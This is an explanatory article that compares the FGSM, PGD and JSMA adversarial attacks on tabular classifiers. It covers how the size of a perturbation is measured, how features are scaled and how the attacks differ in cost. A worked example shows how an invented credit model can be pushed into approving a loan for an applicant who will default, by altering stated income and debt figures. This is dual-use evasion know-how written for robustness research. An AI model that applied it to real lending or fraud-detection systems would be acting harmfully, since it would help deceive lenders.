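# FGSM, JSMA and PGD attacks on tabular classifiers compared by the size of change they need

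## Adversarial changes to tabular records and how their size is measured

A tabular classifier assigns a class to a record of named features, some numerical and some categorical. Banks use such models to sort loan applications into good and bad risks, and network operators use them to tell intrusions from ordinary traffic. Someone who knows how a model works can often make it misclassify a record with a small, well-chosen change to that record. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and projected gradient descent (PGD) all compute such changes, but they spread them over the features differently. Which attack needs the smallest change depends on how one measures size, and there is no single natural measure for tabular data.

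### An attack on one loan record

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the record given to the trained model, not the training data or the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to 1988, in work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when other researchers showed that such changes could fool linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found that attackers can use gradients to compute these changes effectively for both linear models and neural networks.

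LendingClub is an American online lender whose records appear in several studies of these attacks. Suppose an applicant there earns $64,000 a year, spends 16.9% of income on debts, has drawn 54.8% of the available revolving credit and asks for $12,000. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) reports these as the median values among 396,030 loans. Suppose also that this applicant will fail to repay, and that an invented model correctly predicts this, with a 0.40 probability of repayment. Approval requires a probability above 0.50, so the attacker wants to raise it past that threshold while changing the application as little as possible.

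An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute a gradient. Few loan applicants have this access, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses white-box attacks because they show the upper bound of a model's vulnerability.

The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Training calculates how the loss responds to each of the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the record's features to increase the loss, guided by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how the loss responds to each feature.

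The invented model is a logistic regression whose features are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. Its weights are 0.5 on income, −0.8 on the debt ratio, −0.3 on credit utilisation and −0.1 on the loan amount. If p is the model's probability of repayment, the loss for an applicant who will default is −ln(1 − p). The gradient of this loss is p times the weights, which at p = 0.40 is (0.20, −0.32, −0.12, −0.04). Raising income by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the loss by about 0.02, and lowering the debt ratio by the same amount raises it by about 0.03. The same step in the loan amount changes it by only about 0.004. This responsiveness is usually called salience, so the debt ratio is the most salient feature of this record and the loan amount is the least.

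The method works only where the model's output varies smoothly with its input. Ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost, which do well on tabular data, give a constant output within each region of the input space, so they have no useful gradient. For that reason, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) left them out of the experiments in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*.

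### Why a small change to a table is not an invisible one

Researchers developed most of these attacks on images, where a "small" change is easy to define. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, all brightnesses on the same scale from 0 to 255, and people do not notice if each value changes by a few units.

A tabular record has far fewer values to change than an image. The eleven datasets in *TabAttackBench* have between 5 and 105 columns, and the widest, the Adult census data, starts out with only 14 features. The values come in different units, so a change of 5 is trivial in dollars of income and large in percentage points of debt. People also read tables value by value. A loan officer can plainly see an altered income of $82,000, and would miss the change only because they don't know the true figure.

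Categorical features add to the difficulty. Models need numerical input, so engineers usually turn a categorical feature into one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). Housing status becomes three columns, and a tenant is (1, 0, 0). In their 2024 study, He and colleagues preferred this to numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3, which would put "tenant" twice as far from the third category as from the second only because of their order in the list. But gradient attacks can produce invalid one-hot records. An attack that adds or subtracts 0.3 in each column may change the tenant's values to (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which match no housing status. Niewzwaag and colleagues prevent such records by blocking the gradient in the categorical columns.

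A numerically small change can still alter what a record means. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of an employment status that changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk and a refusal would be correct. A changed record can also stay close to the original and still look odd because its features no longer fit together. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows FGSM examples that visibly depart from the distribution of the Adult data, and attributes this to distance measures that ignore correlations between features. The measures described below therefore show only the size of a change, not whether it is plausible or whether anyone would notice it.

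### What ε = 0.3 means in dollars

Features measured in different units, such as dollars and percentage points, must be put on a common scale before changes to them can be added up. The two most common methods are z-scoring and min-max scaling. Z-scoring subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

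A perturbation is the vector of changes that an attack adds to the features, and the attack's budget, ε, is the largest perturbation it may make. Studies state ε in scaled units. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, use z-scores and state that their largest budget, 0.30, allows each feature to change by 0.3 standard deviations. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on large pre-trained models for tables, also uses standardised units, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.50. Under min-max scaling, a budget of 0.3 allows a feature to change by 30% of the distance between its lowest and highest values in the data. Niewzwaag and colleagues give the LendingClub statistics needed to calculate both amounts.

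| Feature | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest value | 0.3 standard deviations | 30% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $61,638 | $0 to $8,706,582 | $18,491 | $2,611,975 |
| Loan amount | $8,357 | $500 to $40,000 | $2,507 | $11,850 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 18.02 | 0 to 9,999 | 5.4 | 3,000 |
| Credit utilisation (%) | 24.45 | 0 to 892.3 | 7.3 | 268 |

The right-hand column is absurd for income because of one very rich applicant. Min-max scaling uses a feature's smallest and largest values, so a single record can change the scale. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, so the ranges in their experiments were narrower than these. Cleaning does not remove the difference between the two scaling methods, which varies from feature to feature. In the uncleaned data, 30% of the range is about 1.4 standard deviations for the loan amount and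 42 for income. An attack that moves every feature "by the same amount" therefore makes a different change under each scaling, and the choice of scaling can also change the result of a comparison between attacks.

Switching a categorical column from 0 to 1 always has size 1 under min-max scaling, but under z-scoring the size depends on how common the category is. It is 2 if half the records belong to the category and about 10 if one in a hundred does, because a rare category has a small standard deviation.

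Two budgets with the same number may therefore allow very different changes. *TabAttackBench* uses min-max scaling and tests budgets from 0.01 to 1. At a budget of 1, a feature can move from one end of its range to the other, so the budget sets no limit.

### Four norms and a percentage

Once the features share a scale, a norm turns the whole perturbation into one number. Write δ for the perturbation and δᵢ for its entry in feature i. Four norms are in common use:

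- L0 is the number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

Suppose the attacker raises the applicant's income by 0.3 standard deviations, lowers the debt ratio by 0.4 standard deviations, and leaves the other two features unchanged. Then δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Two features have changed, so L0 = 2. The absolute changes add up to L1 = 0.7, the Euclidean length is L2 = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the largest absolute change is L∞ = 0.4. This change is enough for the invented model to approve the application. The original probability of 0.40 is 0.405 below the approval threshold in log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its features, and the change adds 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.47.

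A second attacker moves all four features by 0.25, each in the direction that favors approval. This adds 0.25 × 1.7 = 0.425 to the score, which is also enough for approval. The next table compares the two changes.

| Measure | Two features: (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | Four features: (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Average percentage change, all four features | 17.9% | 19.8% |
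| Average percentage change, changed features only | 35.8% | 19.8% |

Both changes do the same job on the same record, and there is no saying which is smaller until someone picks a norm. L0 and L1 favour the concentrated change, L∞ favours the even one, and L2 calls it a draw. (With one-hot columns even L0 needs care: a switch from one category to another alters one feature but two columns.)

The last two rows show the average change as a percentage of the original values. Some of the financial literature prefers this measure because a lender understands "income overstated by 29%" better than "0.3 standard deviations". The result depends on which features are included in the average. The concentrated change is smaller than the even one when all four features are included, because two of its changes are zero, but nearly twice as large when only the changed features are included.

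An average change per feature can be ambiguous. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on a model of LendingClub's loan grades through its 44 continuous features. It reports that an average change of 1.3% per feature was enough to misclassify 95% of the loan profiles, but its chart comparing attacks shows the average percentage change "in the perturbed features". An average of 1.3% over all 44 features could mean 1.3% in every one of them, or 28.6% in each of two and no change in the rest. Percentage changes are also undefined when the original value is zero, as it is for the many applicants with no adverse public record, and the same extra $10,000 of income is a larger percentage of a low salary than of a high one.

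### How often an attack succeeds, and how little it needs

Researchers can test an attack in two ways. They can fix a budget, meaning the largest change allowed to a record, and count how many records the model then misclassifies, or they can look for the smallest change to each record that makes the model misclassify it. Results of the first kind are published far more often, and readers often mistake them for the second.

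Studies define the attack success rate differently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a study of image classifiers, includes only records that the model classified correctly before the attack, as do Sarkar and colleagues. *TabAttackBench* includes every record. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 records correctly and an attack turns 300 of those into errors, while the other 200 stay wrong. The success rate is 37.5% under the first definition and 50% under the second. Under the second definition, even an attack that changes nothing succeeds on the records the model already gets wrong. One logistic regression model in *TabAttackBench* has an accuracy of 63.7%, so the success rate curve for any attack on it starts at 36%.

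Now suppose that FGSM runs on the loan applicant with ε = 0.3. It moves each feature by 0.3 and the model approves the loan. The perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.3, as will the perturbation of every other record in the experiment, because FGSM always uses the full ε. The average size therefore equals the ε that the experimenter chose. The absolute values of the four weights add up to 1.7, so moving each of the applicant's features by only 0.405 / 1.7, or just under 0.239, would have been enough.

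The remedy is to run the attack repeatedly with different budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark on images, doubles ε when the attack fails and halves it when the attack succeeds, until it has one budget that is too small and one that is large enough. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the two. For the loan applicant, a search starting at 0.1 would see the attack fail at 0.1 and 0.2, succeed at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, fail at 0.225 and 0.2375, and succeed at 0.24375, which after eight runs is within about 2% of the right answer. The procedure assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. This is true for a linear model, but with a curved decision boundary a single long step can overshoot into a region where the model is right again.

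Cinà and colleagues class FGSM and PGD as fixed-budget attacks, which look for the greatest loss within a given ε, and JSMA as a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Comparing JSMA's perturbations with FGSM's at a preset ε is therefore unfair. The search over ε makes the two families comparable.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance any attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better attack might find a smaller change. They also argue for plotting the whole curve of accuracy against ε instead of judging by a single budget, because the curves of two models can cross. The curves of two attacks can also cross, so the better attack at ε = 0.05 may be the worse one at ε = 0.3.

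Perturbation efficiency here means how small a perturbation an attack needs to reach a given misclassification rate, under a stated measure of size. On a curve of success rate against perturbation size, it is the size at which the curve reaches the chosen rate, such as 50%. At 50%, this size is the median of the smallest successful perturbations across records, provided that records on which the attack fails are counted as needing an infinitely large one. The same curve also gives the attack's success rate at a fixed perturbation size.

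A more successful attack can also make larger changes, as in an experiment on malware detectors in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026). FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD at every budget, with a best result of 52.9% against 45.2%, but PGD's perturbations were on average 21.4% smaller. The experimenters computed the changes on a neural network and tried them on a random forest, so this was not a white-box test. Because PGD's smaller changes also succeeded less often, the figures don't show which attack would need smaller changes to reach the same success rate.

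Dyrmishi and colleagues use "efficiency" to mean the computing time, memory and model queries that an attack consumes, whereas Sarkar and colleagues use "perturbation efficiency" in connection with the size of the change. The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. On one image model in *AttackBench*, an L1 version of FGSM and a minimum-norm attack called FMN both succeeded on 99% of the images. FGSM took 60 passes through the model, including its search, and FMN took 2,000. But on a scale where 100% means matching the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image, FMN scored 97% and FGSM 26%.

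## How FGSM, PGD and JSMA compute a change

FGSM, PGD and JSMA all start from derivatives but use them differently to compute a change. For the loan applicant with a 0.40 probability of repayment, the gradient of the loss is 0.20 for income, −0.32 for the debt ratio, −0.12 for credit utilisation and −0.04 for the loan amount. The log-odds of repayment must rise by 0.405 for the loan to be approved.

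### FGSM: the same step in every feature

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. FGSM came out of this argument. In a linear model with weights w, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no feature may move by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every feature by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The score then grows by ε × m × n, where n is the number of features and m is the average absolute weight.

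For an image, n is in the hundreds or thousands, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score. The applicant has only four features, with an average absolute weight of 0.425, so at ε = 0.3 the score grows by just 0.3 × 0.425 × 4 = 0.51. Each feature therefore has to change much more than a pixel would.

A neural network is not a linear model, but near any given record it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in the place of the weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore compute the attack as

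x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss, y is the correct class, and the sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1. For logistic regression this is exact: no other perturbation within the same limit does more damage. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

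For the applicant, the signs are (+1, −1, −1, −1). At ε = 0.3, FGSM raises the stated income from $64,000 to $82,491, lowers the debt ratio from 16.9% to 11.5% and credit utilisation from 54.8% to 47.5%, and cuts the loan request from $12,000 to $9,493. The probability of repayment rises to 0.526 and the model approves the loan.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its magnitude, so the debt ratio and the loan amount both move by 0.3 standard deviations, even though the gradient is eight times as large for the debt ratio. The debt ratio contributes 0.24 of the 0.51 added to the score. Reducing the loan by $2,507 contributes only 0.03, or 6% of the total.

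FGSM leaves a feature unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. It moves every other feature the full distance, however small the gradient. If the loan amount's gradient were a hundred thousand times smaller, FGSM would still cut the request by $2,507. Exact zeros are uncommon in a trained model unless it ignores a feature or is so confident that the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. In the second case, FGSM changes nothing. Niewzwaag and colleagues confine their attacks to features that an applicant can change, and setting the other features' gradients to zero is one way to do that.

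*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes ART, an open-source library whose version of FGSM clips the altered record to the valid range of the data. Clipping makes some FGSM perturbations smaller than ε in some features. Suppose a tenant's one-hot columns are (1, 0, 0) and the gradient's signs for them are plus, plus and minus. At ε = 0.3 the result is (1, 0.3, 0), because the first column cannot rise above 1 and the last cannot fall below 0.

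ART's untargeted FGSM also uses the model's predicted class as y, unless the user supplies another label. This makes no difference for records that the model classifies correctly. But if the model already misclassifies a record, the attack pushes it away from the wrong class, which with two classes means towards the right one. The choice of label therefore affects any success rate calculated over all records.

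### Sign-PGD: small steps inside a box

The gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the record. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, even found successful perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, and the match with the gradient's direction worsened as perturbations grew. Their remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each:

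xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which brings the record back whenever it leaves the allowed region. With an L∞ budget, that region is a box around the original record, and the projection works on each feature separately. If ε is 0.3 and a step moves income 0.35 away from its original value, the projection reduces that difference to 0.3 without changing the other features.

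Most of PGD existed before 2017 as the Basic Iterative Method. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes this earlier method, which takes the same clipped sign steps starting from the unaltered record. Mądry and colleagues' version starts from a random point in the box, and can restart from several such points and keep the best result.

The number of steps and the step size together determine how far a feature can move. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. These steps can move a pixel by up to 0.4, so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit of 0.3 in either direction. A pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value can end at most 0.1 above it. On small colour photographs with ε = 8 (on a scale from 0 to 255), they used 7 steps of 2 for training and 20 for their hardest test.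 Seven steps can cover 14 of the 16 units between the lowest and highest allowed values.

Random starts help the attacker avoid places where the gradient is misleading. In their review, Wiyatno and colleagues describe networks whose training against FGSM had distorted the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image pointed the wrong way. Adding a small random move before the FGSM step, a variant called R+FGSM, raised the success rate on such networks. Repeated restarts seem to matter less. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses for each image were close together.

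On tabular data, a random start can increase the size of the change by moving features that have no influence on the prediction. Such a feature has a zero gradient at every step, so it stays where the random draw put it, up to ε from its true value. Protecting a column therefore requires both setting its gradient to zero and excluding it from the random start.

In a linear model, the signs of the gradient never change. If sign-PGD starts from the original record and takes steps of 0.1, the change to each of the loan applicant's features grows to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, after which the projection undoes every further step. The result is the same as a single FGSM step. This also applies to the logistic regression among Niewzwaag and colleagues' three credit models. Sign-PGD can differ from FGSM on a linear model only if it stops as soon as the prediction changes. With steps of 0.01, the applicant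 would then be approved at 0.24 instead of 0.3. But PGD usually runs all its steps, because it is designed to maximise the loss within the budget.

Repeated steps help when the model is curved. Mądry and colleagues measured this on networks they had trained to resist attack. On the colour photographs at ε = 8, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. On the digits at ε = 0.3, it was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They noted that at small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. All these accuracies were measured at a fixed L∞ budget, so we can't infer from them how large a change either attack needed.

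### Raw-gradient PGD: steps in proportion to salience

Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps for convenience, because they make the step size easier to set. Nothing in the idea of projected gradient descent requires them. Sarkar and colleagues left the sign out in their study of LendingClub's loan grades, and called the result PGD as well:

xₜ₊₁ = clip_ε(xₜ + ε · ∇ₓL(xₜ, y))

Here ε both multiplies the gradient and limits the change. With ε = 0.3, the first step raises the applicant's income by 0.060 and lowers the debt ratio by 0.096, credit utilisation by 0.036 and the loan amount by 0.012. Each feature moves in proportion to its gradient, so the debt ratio moves eight times as far as the loan amount. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that this is the likely reason PGD used its budget well in their experiment. Their explanation fits their version of the attack but not sign-PGD, which moves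 every feature by the same amount at each step, whatever its salience.

Even in the raw-gradient version, the changes keep their proportions only until a feature reaches the limit. Suppose clip_ε limits the total change in each feature to 0.3. The applicant is approved after four steps, with a change of (0.27, −0.30, −0.16, −0.05), and the debt ratio has already reached the limit. If the attack continues, the more salient features stay at the limit while the others move toward it. After 20 steps all four features have moved by 0.3, and the perturbation is the same one that FGSM computes in a single step. Raw-gradient PGD makes smaller changes to the less salient features only if it stops early enough or the limit is too large for any feature to reach.

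The size of a raw-gradient step also depends on how confident the model is. The loss gradient of the invented model is p times the weights, so for an applicant with a 0.01 probability of repayment, the gradient is one-fortieth of what it would be at 0.40. The first step in the debt ratio would be 0.0024 instead of 0.096. A fixed number of raw-gradient steps may therefore leave such a record far from the boundary, whereas sign steps have the same length for every record.

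The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a one-step attack called the Fast Gradient Value method, which adds the gradient itself and sets no limit on the change to any single feature. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) covers a similar one-step attack, the Fast Gradient L2 method, which divides the gradient by its Euclidean length. This preserves the proportions between features and gives every record a step of the same L2 size, so the step no longer shrinks when the model is confident.

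The projection can preserve the proportions too. ART multiplies the whole vector by one factor when a perturbation exceeds an L2 budget, but under an L∞ budget it reduces only the changes to features that are over the limit. Attacks called PGD can therefore differ in the form of the step, the norm of the projection and the stopping rule, all of which affect how the attack spreads its change.

### JSMA: a few features, moved a fixed distance

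Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out to alter as few features as possible. They expected this to suit inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images. Their attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker names the class that the model should wrongly output. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the response of every class's output to every feature.
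2. Turn the Jacobian into a saliency map, which scores the features by how much they help the target class.
3. Change the features with the best score by a fixed amount, θ.
4. Stop if the model outputs the target class, if the number of changes reaches a cap, or if no usable features remain. Otherwise start again from the altered record.

The saliency map scores each feature i using aᵢ, the derivative of the target class's output with respect to that feature, and bᵢ, the sum of the corresponding derivatives for all other classes. An attacker who increases features wants aᵢ to be positive and bᵢ to be negative, so the score is aᵢ × |bᵢ| when both conditions hold and zero otherwise. A second map, for decreasing features, reverses both sign conditions.

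Few single features passed this test in practice, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs of features, adding the two a's and the two b's before checking the signs. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each pixel fails the test alone, but the pair passes because its sums are a = 4.5 and b = −5.9.

The original JSMA experiment used images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and θ was +1, the whole range from black to white. The attack therefore set each chosen pixel to its maximum and then removed it from the search. It could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 rounds at two pixels per round. Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 attempts, one for each of nine wrong targets on 30,000 images, and 97.10% succeeded. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. When the attack decreased pixels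 instead of increasing them, only 64.7% of attempts succeeded. These results are from 2015, on one small network, and they measure change by the number of pixels altered. Measured by L∞, changing even one pixel from black to white is the largest change possible.

A percentage cap allows few changes, or none, on a narrow table. For a record with 14 features, a 14.5% cap allows one round, which alters two features. For a record with five features, it allows no changes. Papernot and colleagues apply the cap to the number of rounds, while ART applies it to the number of distinct features changed. The two limits are equivalent when each feature can change only once, as at θ = +1. With a small θ, the same feature can be chosen repeatedly, so a limit on rounds also restricts how far it moves.

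Standardised features have no natural maximum, so the experimenter must choose θ. With θ = 0.1 standard deviations, the decreasing version of JSMA picks the loan applicant's debt ratio and credit utilisation, the pair whose reduction raises the score most. Each round adds 0.11 to the score, and after four rounds both features are down by 0.4 standard deviations and the model approves the loan.

The increasing version does badly on the same record because it must choose a pair of features, and income is the only one whose increase helps. It therefore also raises the loan amount, which does the least harm. Approval takes eleven rounds, by which point the applicant has overstated income by about $67,800 and is asking for $9,200 more than before. With the single-feature map, which Sarkar and colleagues give in the form for increases, the applicant would change only income. Approval would take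 nine rounds, which raise income by 0.9 standard deviations, or about $55,500.

| Attack and settings | Income | Debt ratio | Credit utilisation | Loan amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sign-PGD, ε = 0.3, steps of 0.1, stopped on approval | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Raw-gradient PGD, ε = 0.3, stopped on approval | +0.27 | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
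| JSMA, decreasing pairs, θ = 0.1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| JSMA, increasing pairs, θ = 0.1 | +1.10 | 0 | 0 | +1.10 |

All changes in the table are in standard deviations, and the changes in each row are enough for approval. No version in the table changes only income and the debt ratio, although these are the two most salient features. They have to move in opposite directions, and JSMA moves both features in a pair the same way. This restriction can rule out the best pair in a table of incomes and debts. It matters little for images with a dark background, where most of the useful changes are increases.

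### Probabilities or logits

A classifier's last layer usually produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. JSMA can use the derivatives of either the logits or the probabilities, and the choice changes the saliency map.

If JSMA uses the class probabilities, which always add up to 1, the derivatives of all the classes with respect to any one feature add up to zero. Hence bᵢ = −aᵢ. The two sign conditions then reduce to aᵢ > 0, and the score aᵢ × |bᵢ| becomes aᵢ², the square of the target class's derivative. The same holds for pairs, so the best pair is the two features with the largest target-class derivatives. Nicolae and colleagues explain that ART uses this shortcut, so it does not have to compare every pair.

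Logits have no fixed sum, so the shortcut doesn't work for them. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to three loan grades, A, B and C, and an attacker wants an A. Raising the first feature changes the logits for A, B and C at rates of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. Raising the second changes them at rates of 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. With logits, the JSMA scores are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so JSMA picks the second feature. With probabilities, the derivatives for grade A are 0.144 and 0.122, so it picks the first.

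Papernot and colleagues computed the map from the logits, the layer before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the map less accurate. Their example of two pixels that qualify only as a pair depends on this choice, because it uses derivatives of 5 and 0.1, and the derivatives of class probabilities would have to sum to zero. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), which adds weights to the maps, also describes the first JSMA as a logit attack and reports good results with both logits and probabilities.

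The evidence suggests that JSMA needs fewer changes with probabilities than with logits, the original choice. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) compared the two on handwritten digits and found that targeted JSMA changed an average of 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. Logits worked better on a network trained with defensive distillation, which leaves the gradients of the probabilities close to zero. On that network, the logit version succeeded on all of the images and the probability version on 0.1% of them.

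For two-class models, common in lending and intrusion detection, the probability version of JSMA uses the same information as FGSM. The loss is −ln F, where F is the probability of the correct class, so its gradient is the gradient of F divided by −F. This division scales every entry equally, so the features keep the same ranking by magnitude. FGSM uses only the signs of these derivatives and changes every feature, while JSMA uses their ranking to choose which features to change.

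### Dropping the target class and the fixed direction

With several classes, an attacker using ordinary JSMA has to choose a target class, and some are much harder to reach than others. Wiyatno and Xu removed this requirement in a variant called non-targeted JSMA, which lowers the output of the correct class instead of raising that of a chosen wrong class, and stops at any misclassification. The variant swaps the two saliency maps, so it increases the features that ordinary JSMA would decrease if the correct class were its target. On a two-class model, the variant is essentially the same as ordinary JSMA because there is only one wrong class.

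Maximal JSMA (M-JSMA) can also either increase or decrease features. In each round, it searches every pair of features and every class, then changes the best pair. It records past changes and drops a feature from the search once that feature reverses direction, so it can't keep moving the feature back and forth. For the loan applicant, M-JSMA would lower the debt ratio and credit utilisation, avoiding the poor result of the increasing version. It still moves both features of a pair in the same direction, so it can't pair an increase in income with a decrease in the debt ratio.

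It is less clear how much the variants reduce the number of changed pixels. On handwritten digits, Wiyatno and Xu's 2018 comparison gave 17.9 changed pixels for targeted JSMA, 18.8 for the non-targeted version and 14.1 for M-JSMA. The 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues gives 34.8, 17.6 and 14.9. Removing the target slightly increased the number of changes in the first paper and roughly halved it in the second, although both papers describe choosing the easiest target for each image. M-JSMA needed the fewest changes on digits in both papers, but on small colour photographs in the 2018 comparison it needed 19.1, against 15.5 for targeted JSMA.

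Wiyatno and Xu also tried M-JSMA with a smaller θ and a limit on how far each pixel could move, which made the perturbation larger in L0 but smaller in L2. With θ = 1, the attack changed 14.9 pixels per digit and the perturbation had an L2 length of 3.04. With θ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, it changed 31.5 pixels per digit, but the L2 length fell to 1.71. The success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%.

### What each attack costs to run

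FGSM needs one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. ART has an option that searches for the smallest sufficient ε by trying a small value, then twice that, then three times, until the prediction changes. In steps of 0.05, it would stop at 0.25 for the loan applicant. Every attempt uses the same gradient, computed at the original record, so in principle each further attempt needs only one more prediction.

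PGD needs a new gradient at every step, and each step starts from the result of the one before. A run of 40 steps takes 40 gradients, and 100 steps with 20 restarts take 2,000. Searching over ε multiplies this number, because PGD has to be rerun for each value tried.

JSMA computes a Jacobian in every round. Software that works backwards from the outputs makes one pass per class, so with ten classes, the average successful attack on a digit, which changes 32 pixels in 16 rounds, would take 160 passes. JSMA also has to search for the best pair of inputs to change, and there are 306,936 pairs in an image with 784 pixels and 4.7 million in a colour image with 3,072 values. Papernot and colleagues still needed less than a second per digit, but the amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the image and the number of classes.

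*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Jacobian with two gradients, one for lowering the current class's score and one for raising the others. It scales and adds the two gradients, then changes the pixels with the highest totals. To improve the odds of success, it first tries the most likely alternative classes, about √N of them for N classes. By the paper's analysis, this reduces computation from the order of M²N to M√N, where M is the number of pixels.

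| Images | Attack | Success rate | Time per image (microseconds) | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61,166 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 | 1.75 |

JSMA and FastJSMA could each alter eight pixels per image. FastJSMA was about 35 times faster with 10 classes and 81 times faster with 100. Their success rates were similar, but with 100 classes FastJSMA made larger changes in L2. FastJSMA also ran on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where JSMA ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

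Some of this speedup comes from comparing against a slow version of JSMA. Gao and colleagues timed a version that computes the full Jacobian and compares pairs of features, but neither step is necessary when the attack uses probabilities. The softmax identity reduces the search to finding the two largest derivatives, and a non-targeted attack needs only the gradient for the current class, which takes one backward pass.

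The original JSMA takes enough computation on large images to be worth avoiding there, but this is hardly a problem for tabular classifiers such as credit models. A record with 44 continuous features, as in the study by Sarkar and colleagues, has 946 feature pairs, and a two-class model needs one gradient per round.

### Tree ensembles need a substitute model

None of these algorithms can run directly on tree ensembles such as XGBoost, because these models have no useful gradient. Every derivative is zero, so FGSM and both versions of PGD add nothing to the record, and JSMA finds no feature with a positive score. Estimating the gradient from tiny changes to the input also fails, because the output stays the same.

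ART's gradient attacks accept only models that can return a gradient. For tree models, ART has a separate interface that returns the trees themselves, and it includes an attack made for decision trees. To use FGSM, PGD or JSMA on a tree ensemble, an attacker first trains a substitute, such as a neural network, on similar data or on the ensemble's own predictions. The attacker computes the perturbation on the substitute and then submits the altered record to the ensemble.

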